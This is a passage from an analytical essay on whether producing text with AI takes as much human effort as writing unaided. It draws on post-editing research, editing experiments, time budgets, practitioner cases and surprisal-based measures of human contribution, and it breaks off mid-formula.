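In September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion piece under a headline that began "A robot wrote this entire article". The prompt gave GPT-3 the opening lines and asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that the computer science student Liam Porr generated eight essays because GPT-3's quality varied so much, and that the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. In a note below the piece, the editors wrote that they could have run any one of the essays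 whole, and that the piece "took less time to edit than many human op-eds" (quoted in part in The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype*, 2020).

If that is right, the essay is evidence against the equal-effort claim. A human author spends hours writing an op-ed before anyone edits it, and nobody spent those hours here. Eight 500-word essays take about 17 minutes to read. But The Guardian published neither the eight originals nor a list of its changes, so outsiders can't tell how much work the editors did.

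The critics complained that the editors had done too much. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and claiming that the spammers had composed Hamlet. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, called it "an absolute joke" and would rather have seen the eight essays. Their complaint has a statistical basis. The best of eight drafts is about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. If quality varied independently between paragraphs, choosing the best version of each of ten paragraphs would improve the essay about three times as much as choosing the best whole draft, because strong and weak paragraphs partly cancel out within a draft. Real paragraphs depend on one another, so the advantage is smaller, but a reader who sees only the spliced version will still overrate the model.

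Fontanella-Khan replied that pulling out the best arguments is "what we do with human writers", but human writers don't normally send in eight versions of a column for the editor to combine. Fontanella-Khan also said the piece represented the best GPT-3 could do, and so conceded the critics' point about typical output.

### Bennett Miller's images

The largest-scale curating has involved images. According to Chiang, the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to get the twenty he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. That ratio is probably too high. Business Insider's *'Moneyball' director Bennett Miller's AI art is on display now at Gagosian* (2023) put the count at more than 20,000 when twenty prints were on show in New York, and a Gagosian press release (2024) links the archive of over 100,000 to three exhibitions. Even by Chiang's figures, choosing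 twenty images from 100,000 provides only as much information as answering about 271 yes-or-no questions, or fewer than 14 per chosen image.

Selecting from this many images is feasible because people can reject a picture at a glance. At five seconds each, viewing 100,000 images takes about 139 hours. Reading 100,000 drafts of 1,000 words would take nearly 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

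Miller told Artnet News, in *‘Layers Upon Layers of Fiction’* (2023), that the work began as a "guessing game type search" and became a process of manipulating the outputs again and again. In effect, he selected in rounds and coached the model in between. He also used cropping, blurring and selective focus. But he deliberately left the model room. He told Jebb (2025), in *By ‘giving space’ to generative AI, Hollywood director Bennett Miller is creating*, that demanding a literal match to the description means "strangling the medium", and compared himself to a director who wants actors and designers to surprise him. The artist David Sheldrick found something similar when he used an image model to blend pairs of old colour slides. Choosing the pairs himself gave repetitive results, and random pairing gave better ones. Loose instructions make the outputs vary more, so there is more to gain from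 selecting among them.

Chiang reports that Miller could not get comparable results from later releases of DALL-E. Miller's judgment of images had presumably not declined, so the exhibited pictures must owe much to the earlier version he used.

### What selectors get credit for

An anthologist may read thousands of poems to choose a hundred, which can take longer than writing a book of poems. The anthologist gets credit on the cover as editor, for taste and knowledge of the field, but each poem is still credited to its poet.

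Photographers who worked on film used contact sheets, which show every frame of a roll as a small print, and might enlarge one frame out of 36. They got credit for the picture even when a magazine's picture editor chose the frame, so the credit didn't depend on making the selection. Chiang says the art of photography lies in the many choices a photographer makes with the camera, and most of those come before the contact sheet.

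A found-text poet takes sentences from a newspaper or a manual and presents them as a poem. The poet gets credit for noticing the passage, cutting it and breaking it into lines, even when readers know that someone else wrote the words. Chiang imagines a student who is just as open about her source. She hands in a five-page quotation as her paper, explaining that it conveys what she wanted to say better than she could. She may have selected well, but the assignment was to work out her own argument.

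Someone who types a short prompt and keeps the best of fifty essays is closest to the anthologist, but has no other writers to credit. Someone who writes a detailed prompt and goes through several rounds of revision is more plausibly compared to the photographer, because they helped shape the drafts they chose from. By these customs, which copyright law need not follow, a curator who wants more than an editor's credit must base the claim on coaching, cutting or rewriting, not on how many drafts they rejected.

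## Editing and checking a machine's draft

An editor can change any word in a draft, and so can determine far more of a text than someone who only chooses among drafts. But the hours an editor spends are a poor guide to how much of the text they determined, because much of the work leaves the words unchanged.

Suppose a model's draft of a local history contains the sentence "The mill closed in 1931, a loss that would reshape the town for generations." The date may be wrong, and the editor can't tell from the sentence alone, so they have to look it up. The second half may be padding, which the editor can cut, or it may be filling the place of something worth saying, such as where the workers went, which the editor then has to find out and write. Even if everything is true and relevant, the editor may reword the sentence because it doesn't sound like the rest of their prose. So editing a machine's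 draft involves reading, finding faults, choosing whether to repair or replace sentences, checking facts and restoring a voice. If the date is right and the editor keeps the rest, none of this work is visible in the finished text.

Editors differ widely in how much they replace. In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), translators worked from ChatGPT's version of *They Die Strangers* by the Yemeni writer Mohammad Abdulwali. Some changed little or nothing, while others discarded the passage and translated it themselves. Leaving a sentence alone can also take judgement. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human revisers changed 52 per cent of the segments in human translators' drafts, while language models on the same task overwrote 87 to 99 per cent.

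### Few changes, much thought

Translators have been correcting machine drafts, on and off, since around 1960, so translation researchers have studied the effort involved the longest. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) surveys their work. Krings introduced the distinction between temporal, technical and cognitive effort, and treated the three as linked. The time a correction takes (temporal effort) includes both changing the words (technical effort) and noticing the error and planning the fix (cognitive effort).

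The usual measure of technical effort is the Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate, or HTER. A program works out the fewest changes that would turn the machine's draft into the edited version, and divides that number by the length of the edited version:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + replacements + moves) ÷ words in the edited version

HTER compares only the first version of a text with the last. An editor who corrects one date in a 20-word sentence therefore scores 5 per cent, whether they knew the right date or spent an hour in an archive finding it. If they try three other wordings and then return to the machine's, they score zero. Keystroke logs also record the abandoned attempts, so they measure technical effort better.

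Editing time often doesn't match the number of changes. According to Koponen, changing a word's form or swapping one noun for another tends to be quick, while correcting word order or a mistranslated idiom takes longer. Editors also vary more in the time and keystrokes they use than in the number of changes they end up making.

A low HTER can reflect an editor's restraint as well as a good draft. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators who corrected specialised texts averaged 8.0, or about eight changes per 100 words, while experts in language technology scored more than ten points higher. The translators probably made fewer changes because they know the profession's post-editing guidelines, which commonly advise keeping as much of the machine's wording as possible.

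### Revising scientific abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how people edit a language model's prose. The researchers took 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They recruited 300 people with a background in the field, most of them students, to revise three abstracts each. The analysis excluded three people whose responses were malformed. Some people edited the published abstracts and others the AI versions, and half of each group knew which kind they had. Reviewers compared every edited abstract with the published one and voted on whether to accept it. Editors were paid $15, plus another $15 if the reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their abstracts.

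Hazra and colleagues measured editing by edit distance, the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other.

| Abstract | Editors knew the source | Average edit distance, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who did not know the source of the abstracts changed the AI ones about 21 per cent less than the human ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029) but only about 0.2 standard deviations, because individual editors varied so much. Editors also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 against 68 out of 100), and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable.

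Editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, a reversal that was also significant (p = 0.012). Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academics recognise the quirks of machine prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. That seems plausible, but few of the participants had doctorates, and the experiment can't show whether those who did saw more faults or had stronger preferences.

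These numbers are weak evidence of how much editing the drafts needed. Conferences had already published the human abstracts, so most of the changes to them were optional. Telling people that experts had written an abstract cut their edits by a fifth. The experiment also can't show whether editing saved any work, because nobody wrote an abstract from scratch.

The editing mostly failed to remove the machine's style. Hazra and colleagues ran the edited AI abstracts through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Of the abstracts whose editors had not known the source, 18 per cent were no longer classified as AI-written, compared with 23 per cent of those whose editors had known. The editors were trying to get an abstract accepted, not to make it sound like themselves, so this is weak evidence about people who edit to restore their own voice. It does suggest that such people have to change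 more than an ordinary edit would.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analyzed the keystrokes behind these edits. After discarding 22 sessions in which the editor seemed to have used AI, they had 869 logs containing 236,033 edits. They grouped the edits into bursts, starting a new burst when the editor paused for more than two seconds or jumped to another part of the text. The median burst lasted 16 seconds, and the median pause before a burst lasted 34 seconds.

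A typical editor spent about twice as long pausing as typing, and edit distance doesn't measure the pauses. These varied widely, with a standard deviation of 308 seconds. Not all of that time was spent thinking about the abstract, since some editors were probably reading the extracts from the paper or had left their desks. But the proportions fit Krings's account, in which editors spend longer finding a fault and deciding what to do than making the visible change.

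In about 30 per cent of the logged editing bursts, people substituted one wording for another. They added text in 28 per cent, cut it in 23 per cent, and restructured a sentence or more in 19 per cent. Among editors with at least a master's degree, knowing that an abstract came from AI lowered the share of restructuring by 16 percentage points and raised the share of substitution by 19. Knowing that a human wrote it had roughly the reverse effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text, but the editors may also have trusted the AI's organisation and distrusted its phrasing. Either way, when these editors knew that AI had written the first draft, they did less restructuring, which is the kind of editing most like writing.

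Before editing, the AI abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones (by about half a standard deviation) but were less coherent overall, by a similar margin, according to 25 automatic indicators of style. Both differences remained after editing. People improved the weakest passages and tended to make the strongest ones slightly worse. Some of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average even without any real effect, and the indicators are not a reader's judgement. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more editing makes a text better.

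Using another model to do the editing had a similar result. Da Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to revise the same abstracts. The weaker half rose on average from the 27th percentile to the 47th, but the most coherent abstracts became less coherent. When asked to change one phrase, the models often altered whole sentences around it. A person who delegates the editing therefore still has to read the result and decide what to put back.

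### Good drafts, poor drafts and pay

Whether a machine's draft saves work depends mostly on how good it is. Koponen describes a study at the software company Autodesk in which 12 professional translators completed 74 per cent more words an hour when they post-edited a machine's draft than when they translated from scratch, though the gain varied considerably between them. The company's reviewers marked more of the manually translated sentences than post-edited ones as needing correction. Two smaller studies found no significant gain in speed, perhaps because the participants were new to post-editing. More recently, Huang and Zhou have described an emerging consensus that post-editing is faster and less mentally tiring than translating from scratch for several language pairs.

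Correcting a poor machine translation can take longer than translating the text from scratch. The extra time probably goes on working out what is wrong with each sentence and trying to fix it before giving up, since reading a 1,000-word draft at 240 words a minute takes only about four minutes. An editor who could see at a glance that a draft was hopeless would lose very little time by discarding it.

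Tools meant to help editors diagnose errors have had mixed results. Yao, Han and Li (2025), in *Measuring translation trainees’ effort in AI-assisted post-editing*, had 26 postgraduate students correct machine translations from English into Chinese, with suggestions and reasoning from GPT-4 for half of the tasks. The suggestions saved no significant time and increased technical effort, while pauses and eye movements gave conflicting signs of cognitive effort. Reading a suggestion and deciding whether to trust it also takes effort. In *QE4PE* (2025), software highlighted words that were likely to be wrong. Two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked up to twice as slowly with them on biomedical texts, but the same proportion worked up to three times as fast with them on social media posts.

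Translation also has a market price for correcting a machine's draft that can be compared with the price of doing the work yourself, which AI-assisted writing mostly lacks. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, which is 40 per cent less. At those rates, translators earn less per hour from post-editing unless they work at least 1.67 times as fast. Koponen quotes an estimate that post-editing raises a professional's daily output from 2,000 words to 3,500. At the Belgian averages, that translator would earn €200 a day translating and €210 post-editing, so almost the whole saving would go to the agency or its client.

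The price is an imperfect measure of effort because it also reflects bargaining power. Palmer (2026), in *Beyond words*, an article for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, points out that agencies set the lower rates by assuming a gain in productivity, and that the translator absorbs the loss if the gain doesn't arrive. Some companies pay only for the segments that the editor changed. They are paying for technical effort but not cognitive effort, because an editor has to read and judge a correct sentence before leaving it alone. Of the 81 Belgian freelancers whom Girletti and Lefer asked, 59 thought an hourly rate the most suitable for post-editing, and many explained that it accounts for the quality of the draft.

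### The same task with a better draft

Audio description is narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) tested how the quality of a draft affects the editing of these descriptions. Thirty beginners each described five videos of about two minutes. They wrote one description from scratch and edited two poor drafts and two good ones. GPT-4o wrote the poor drafts from little more than the instruction "describe the scene". For the good drafts, it also had professional guidelines, the dialogue and a record of earlier scenes, and further steps shortened the descriptions to fit the pauses in the soundtrack. The averages for the easier videos were as follows:

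| Starting point | Minutes | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 42.4 |
| Poor draft | 30.0 | 37.2 |
| Good draft | 14.0 | 29.2 |

A good draft cut the time by nearly two-thirds, which is strong evidence against premise 2 for this kind of text. Poor drafts also saved time on average compared with starting from a blank page, but that difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the drafts slowed people down. Four participants said that a poor draft could be more work than no draft.

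People also edited poor drafts more heavily. They deleted 11.3 descriptions per video on average and reworded 5.6, compared with 1.1 and 2.4 when the draft was good. Do and colleagues built an index of contribution that combines changes in wording, timing, playback and voice. By this measure, the human editor contributed 33 per cent of the result when the draft was poor and 7 per cent when it was good.

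The surest way to a larger share was to start from a worse draft, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base authorship on labour. More than four-fifths of the deletions removed descriptions that repeated a neighbouring one, which takes time but little judgement. The index also counts real decisions, such as turning a flat account of a cooking step into an instruction. But people with good drafts could make the same decisions, and although most of them reworded something, on average they kept nearly all of the draft.

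### What editors miss

One of the good drafts, for an origami tutorial, said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected the error. The correction changes two characters, so it barely counts as technical effort, but a blind listener who followed the draft would have folded the wrong shape.

Another video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both drafts left out. Of the 16 people who wrote from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the 8 who edited the good draft added it, but only 1 of the 6 who edited the poor one did. The groups are tiny, but the order makes sense, because people with no draft had to watch the video to have anything to say, and people with the poor draft had much else to fix. One participant complained that the text was "interrupting watching the video".

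A draft's wording can also limit what an editor thinks of changing, an effect called anchoring. One person editing a poor draft about a clip from the film *Tangled* added a missing action but kept the draft's phrase "the woman" for Rapunzel. This is further evidence against premise 3. Like people who accept a model's suggestions as they type, an editor mostly asks whether what is on the page is acceptable, and so doesn't readily notice what is missing.

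Editors also can't always tell where the information in a fluent draft came from. One draft mentioned "chili sauce", which a participant changed to ketchup. The video showed only something red. GPT-4o had taken the chili from the video's written description on YouTube, which the editors could not see, so the edit replaced a sourced detail with a guess.

### The cost of checking

People who edit machine translations can check a suspected error against the original text, and they do much worse without it. Koponen reports one experiment in which people edited without seeing the original, and only 26 to 35 per cent of the resulting sentences were both fluent and faithful. In another, participants got the meaning right in about half the sentences. Someone who edits a model's essay without opening its sources is in a similar position, because they can make every sentence read well but can't tell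 which ones are false.

The audio-description experiment gives a rough idea of how long checking takes when the evidence is close at hand. People with good drafts made about five changes and took 14 minutes per two-minute video. Some of that time went on operating the software, but much of it must have gone on watching, listening and comparing. Articles and reports are usually harder to check, because the evidence is scattered over many documents that the editor still has to find.

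Invented references and quotations are the best-known example. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid for a report on a welfare compliance system. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. Rudge noticed one reference because it credited a law professor with a book that seemed outside her field. An editor without that knowledge would have had to look up every title to find the false ones.

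Suppose a draft has 30 references, and an editor needs three minutes to find each one and confirm that it supports the sentence it follows. Checking them all takes 90 minutes, whether the model invented ten of them or none. If one reference in ten is false, the editor finds an error every half hour on average. If a better model reduces that to one in a hundred, the editor works five hours for each error. Checking feels more pointless as drafts improve, although a single invented quotation can still discredit the whole text.

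Spot checks save time but give weak protection against false references. If one of the 30 references is false, checking ten at random has a one-in-three chance of finding it. If three are false, the chance of finding at least one rises to 72 per cent, and finding one might make the editor distrust the draft and check the rest. The chance that the first ten include all three is only about 3 per cent.

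Some checking is easy to automate. Software can look up whether a book exists or whether a quoted sentence appears in a court judgment. It is harder to establish whether a real article supports the claim attached to it, and someone usually has to read the relevant pages. Writers who work from their own notes have done most of that reading before the first draft, so when they check it they mostly look for slips. People who use a model can get part of the same advantage by choosing the sources and quotations themselves and telling the model to use no others. They can then compare the draft with a short list of documents they already know, but they have spent the time on research instead.

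## Adding up the time

Moving work from checking to research, or from editing to prompting, saves nothing in itself. What matters for the equal-effort claim is the total:

time with AI = prompting + reading outputs + editing + checking

Measured in time, the equal-effort claim is true if this total matches the time needed to write the text unaided, including planning, research, revision and fact-checking as well as typing. Both totals should include work the person would do either way, such as interviewing a source. Leaving it out doesn't change the number of minutes saved, but it makes the percentage saved look larger. For example, saving one hour on a reported article cuts the time by half if only two hours of drafting are counted, but by a tenth if all ten hours of work are. Time spent writing instructions that serve many texts, like Parrott's, counts as prompting time and is divided by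 the number of texts.

### A routine report and a personal essay

Suppose a project manager writes a 1,000-word monthly report containing twenty facts and figures. Without a model, this takes 90 minutes: 56 to write it at 18 words a minute, 20 to revise it and 14 to check it. Suppose also that a writer spends four hours, mostly thinking, on a 1,000-word personal essay of 50 sentences, or 4.8 minutes per sentence. The table shows how long each text might take with a model. The times are invented but plausible.

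| Minutes | Report, manager supplies the facts | Report, model finds the facts | Essay, writer replaces 10 sentences | Essay, writer replaces 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Reading outputs | 8 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Editing | 12 | 12 | 48 | 192 |
| Checking | 20 | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total with AI** | **50** | **102** | **114** | **258** |
| **Unaided** | **90** | **90** | **240** | **240** |

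A manager who pastes the figures for a report into the prompt can compare each one with its source in a minute. If the model instead gathers the facts from old e-mails and shared files, the prompt is shorter, but tracing each fact takes perhaps four minutes. Because of that checking, a manager who already knew the facts would have finished sooner by writing the report alone. One who didn't know them would have had to look them up anyway, and might still save time with the model.

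Checking the facts in the essay takes little time, because they are the writer's own memories. But the writer has to put those memories into the prompt and then read, say, five drafts. The remaining time depends on how many sentences the writer replaces. If a new sentence takes as long as it would have in an unaided essay, replacing ten still saves more than half the time, but replacing 36 saves none.

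### Short texts

With very short texts, prompting and reading can also take longer than the writing they replace, because there is so little to write. Four experiments give times for short tasks. Bhat and colleagues analysed opinions that people wrote while a model suggested ways to continue their sentences. Li and colleagues compared essays and stories written alone with those that started from ChatGPT's draft. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to answer e-mails as if they worked for a legislator. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, asked people to reply to hateful posts. The times in the table are averages.

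| Task | People | Model | Help | Minutes alone | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short opinion on social media | 1,291 | GPT-3 | Suggestions while typing | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Three e-mails to constituents | 80 | GPT-3 | Suggested sentences | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Three e-mails to constituents | 80 | GPT-3 | Full drafts | 16.4 | 8.5 |
| Essay or story of 200–250 words | 379 in all | ChatGPT | Full draft, then chat | 13.7 | 11.3 |
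| Reply to a hateful post | 10 | Llama 3.3 70B | Three drafts based on the person's ideas | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The e-mail experiment gives the clearest evidence that the interface matters, because the task and the model stayed the same. Fu and colleagues randomly assigned 40 people to get full drafts, 40 to get suggested sentences, and 40 to get no help. Full drafts nearly halved the writing time, while suggested sentences made no significant difference. People with suggested sentences still had to plan each reply, and they spent nearly four minutes choosing among the suggestions and used about half of them.

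In the group with full drafts, an average of three-quarters of the words in the replies came from the machine, and people left a quarter of the drafts unedited. They therefore spent very little time editing and probably not much checking. Their replies were also shorter, but that explains only part of the difference. A real legislator's office would presumably check more carefully than volunteers earning $5, and so would save less time.

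Suggestions while typing also saved little time in the opinion experiment. The median time was 213 seconds with AI and 237 without, a saving of about 10 per cent. The saving in mean time was 7.5 per cent. It seems odd that the people with AI finished sooner, since they had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 seconds, nearly half the session, and weren't typing during that time.

This is because people also pause when they write alone. The software showed a suggestion after about two seconds without typing. Bhat and colleagues simulated this for the unaided group and found that suggestions would have been visible for an average of 72 seconds. Unaided writers therefore spent 72 seconds in long pauses and 197 seconds on everything else, mostly typing. People with AI spent about 110 seconds in pauses and 139 on everything else. The suggestions saved them 58 seconds of typing, or roughly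 30 per cent, which fits the 31 per cent of the text they took from the model. But they spent 38 of those seconds on longer pauses.

The model also influenced what people wrote about. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that it came up in the finished text were roughly four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65 per cent higher. Part of this is because the model was continuing what people had already begun to say. But that can't explain why people whose model favoured social media wrote about noticeably different topics from people whose model criticised it.

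In the interviews, one person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment. Another disliked the suggestions and argued against them, so even rejected text influenced the writing. People still felt in control because they could change anything. These findings complicate the case for basing authorship on hours. Writing with the model took almost the same time as unaided writing, as premise 2 requires, but part of the thinking had shifted to the model.

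Replying to hateful posts took 54 per cent longer with AI, and nine of the ten participants were slower. Schmidt and Koch's tool required people to enter the post, type their own ideas, choose a role, a tone and a length, and then pick and edit one of three drafts. These steps may explain the delay, since typing out the ideas is already much of the work of a reply that takes two and a half minutes to write, but the researchers did not record how long each step took. Everyone wrote unaided first and then answered the same posts with the tool. The repetition should have made them faster the second time, though they were also learning new software.

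Li and colleagues found a significant time saving only for argumentative essays that started from ChatGPT's draft. Stories took about as long with a ChatGPT draft as without one, and having ChatGPT polish a person's own text saved no significant time in either genre. They suggest that a model can easily supply the structure and evidence of an argument, while the work in a story is inventing characters and plot. The 11.3 minutes is a statistical prediction for someone who accepted $2.15 instead of $3 to use the AI. People chose how they worked, so those who took the lower fee may also have been in more of a hurry.

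The best-known early experiment found a larger effect. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and short reports. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised the scores that graders gave the work. The tasks were self-contained, so people had few outside facts to check.

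All these experiments used models well behind those of late 2026. Better drafts need less editing, but people don't read them any faster, and they still have to tell the model what they want to say.

### Long documents

Few people write a long document twice, so studies of long documents usually have to estimate how long the unaided version would have taken. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists assessed the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents. A tool based on Google's Gemini model wrote the first draft, and the scientists took the text through 104 versions. They logged 46 hours and 33 minutes in total, about three and a half hours each, to produce a report of nearly 8,000 words.

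The participants estimated that comparable work normally takes 100 to 200 hours. If so, the tool saved them between 53 and 77 per cent of the time. But the study had no control group, and the scientists who made the estimate are also its co-authors, alongside Google DeepMind staff. The log covers only time spent in the tool, so it misses any reading the scientists did elsewhere. It also leaves out the preparation, which included collecting about 1,660 papers for the tool to search. On the other hand, it may include some idle time, because the clock ran for up to 15 minutes after a person stopped working.

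The time spent on each section is more informative than the total. The introduction and conclusion took five or six minutes per 100 finished words, while the section on evidence that the currents are slowing took 37 and the section on impacts and risks took 44. The scientists used the same tool and model throughout, but how much they had to add and verify varied by section. They expanded the evidence section from 675 words to 2,376 and its references from 7 to 31, while the introduction grew by only 25 words and one reference.

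Some of the most important corrections were very short. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents are weakening, and they lowered the stated confidence that human activity is responsible from "medium" to "low". Someone who already knows the research can spot such errors much faster than a newcomer, which is one reason the same draft might save one person time but slow another down.

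*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger saving, 97 per cent of drafting time. The documents were the summaries of laboratory and animal studies that a company submits before testing a drug on people. AutoIND, a tool running on GPT-4 Turbo, produced first drafts of one set from 61 study reports in 3.7 hours and of another from 58 reports in 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that drafting each set by hand would have taken about 100 hours.

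These figures cover only the first draft, before most of the editing and checking. The drafts were three to five times as long as documents by experts. An assessor gave them 70 and 78 per cent for quality and judged that they contained no critical errors. But they left out required details, confused an increase with a decrease and assigned safe doses to test-tube studies, which can't establish one. Eser and colleagues did not measure how long it would take to fix these problems. If it took 50 hours, the saving would fall from 97 per cent to about 47, even without counting the time a writer and an engineer had spent adjusting the prompts. The result is good evidence for the widely accepted claim that a machine drafts quickly. Eser and colleagues work for Weave, which makes the tool, or for Takeda, the drug company whose documents it summarised.

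### 136 edits and 371 novels

Practitioners differ even more than the experiments do. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz gives an AI agent an idea, some data or a transcript, and it drafts a blog post in seconds. He then goes through the draft line by line, telling the agent what to change, aloud or in writing, rather than typing in the text himself, and reviews the result. He expected this method to get posts out faster, but it didn't. The median stayed at 136 line edits per post.

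The agent's system updates its guide to Tunguz's style every night, so he shouldn't have to keep making the same correction. If his standards had stayed the same, the number of edits should have fallen. Either the guide doesn't work very well or he keeps finding new things to improve. Tunguz believes that the same amount of work now produces better posts, and had a panel of AI models score fifteen posts from each year from 2021 to 2026. On a 5-point scale, the 10th percentile rose from 2.59 to 3.81, and the best posts improved about half as much. This is weak evidence, because AI judges may prefer prose that AI helped to write. Tunguz also doesn't say how many hours he works on a post. His 136 edits would take 34 minutes at 15 seconds each, or well over two hours at a minute each.

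The South African romance novelist who writes as Coral Hart is at the other extreme. She had produced 371 titles since February 2025, according to an AFP interview in The Straits Times, *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She first spent three months learning how the models behave and building a system that could produce a book. For each novel, she decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outline, and the system drafts the whole book in one sequence. She then has AI check the draft for structural problems, and then for continuity errors such as dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. Finally, a human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

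Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, calculates that Hart publishes a book every 1.75 days. Working eight hours a day with no days off, she would have 14 hours per book. Reading a 50,000-word novel once takes about three and a half hours at 240 words a minute, and typing one at 18 words a minute would take 46 hours, before any planning. So Hart may be reading her books, but she can't be putting anything like a novelist's usual hours into each one. She was also much slower before she used AI, writing several dozen books in 14 years in publishing. The three months of preparation barely change the comparison, since at eight hours a day they add about two hours per title.

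Hart's method used to take much more work. When she started, she generated one paragraph at a time and usually needed two or three prompts for each. At 100 words per paragraph, a 50,000-word novel would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 prompts. The equal-effort claim may have been much closer to the truth for her first AI novels than for her latest, which are in the same genre. People who formed their view of AI writing in early 2025 may be describing work that this kind of book largely no longer requires.

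Much of the difference between Tunguz and Hart comes from the standards they apply. Tunguz works on a post until he thinks the argument is convincing, and he can always raise that standard. Hart judges her novels by whether they sell, and argues that readers return bad books. She aims most of her titles at particular groups of readers whose tastes she has researched. If a novel gives them what they want, she has no reason to make 136 changes to each chapter.

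Skill affects how long writing takes both with and without AI. Hart's years in publishing probably help her write outlines that a model can follow, which saves editing later. But fluent writers already write quickly unaided, so they have less time to save. Li and colleagues found that people with little confidence in their essay writing would give up $0.68 of a $3 fee to start from ChatGPT's draft, while more confident people would give up only $0.17. Confident story writers would have wanted an extra $0.36 to let ChatGPT polish their text.

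### Judging one's own savings

Most people who estimate how much time AI saves them haven't timed themselves working both with and without it, so their estimates may reflect how hard the work felt. Li and colleagues found that people who had ChatGPT polish their argumentative essays reported a lower mental load than people who wrote alone, but took about as long. Someone in that position could easily believe they had saved time. Similarly, people who used Schmidt and Koch's tool to reply to hateful posts rated it well overall, though it slowed nearly all of them down.

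The climate scientists had just used the same tool on the same document, but they disagreed by a factor of three or more about how much it had sped up the work. Seven of the 13 thought it had made the work two to three times as fast, which matches their estimate of 100 to 200 hours for normal practice. Four put the gain at more than tenfold, which would mean more than 465 hours without AI, since the group logged 46.5 hours. Perhaps those four were thinking of their own sections, or of the drafting alone.

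In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly compared 16 experienced programmers' estimates of how AI affected their speed with measured times. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. In February 2026, METR reported that newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but that so many now refused to work without AI that it could not measure the gain reliably.

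If writers make the same mistake, they overestimate their savings, and some who think they save a little time may be saving none. But METR's programmers had little to gain from their answers. A columnist accused of letting a machine write has a reason to remember the work as long and hard. Hart has trained several hundred people in her method and is about to launch software for authors who use AI, so she has a reason to stress how fast the method is.

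## Measuring how much of a text came from the person

Even an accurate record of the time someone spent on a text would not show how much of it came from them. Some researchers try to measure that share by comparing the prompt with the finished text, while others use a log of the edits or the rhythm of the typing.

### Surprisal

A token's surprisal measures how improbable it is according to a language model. If the model gives the token a probability of p, its surprisal is −log₂(p) bits. In the earlier example of "The meeting ran", "late" (probability 0.5) has a surprisal of 1 bit and "smoothly" (0.1) has 3.3 bits. One bit is also the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which give surprisal in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens,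 where each token's probability is based on the tokens before it.

A prompt changes the probabilities and therefore the surprisal. If the prompt mentions that everyone at the meeting agreed, the model might raise the probability of "smoothly" to 0.8, and the word's surprisal would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.3. The prompt would then account for 3 of the 3.3 bits.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply this idea to whole texts:

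human-contribution score = 1 − I(y|x) ÷ I(y)

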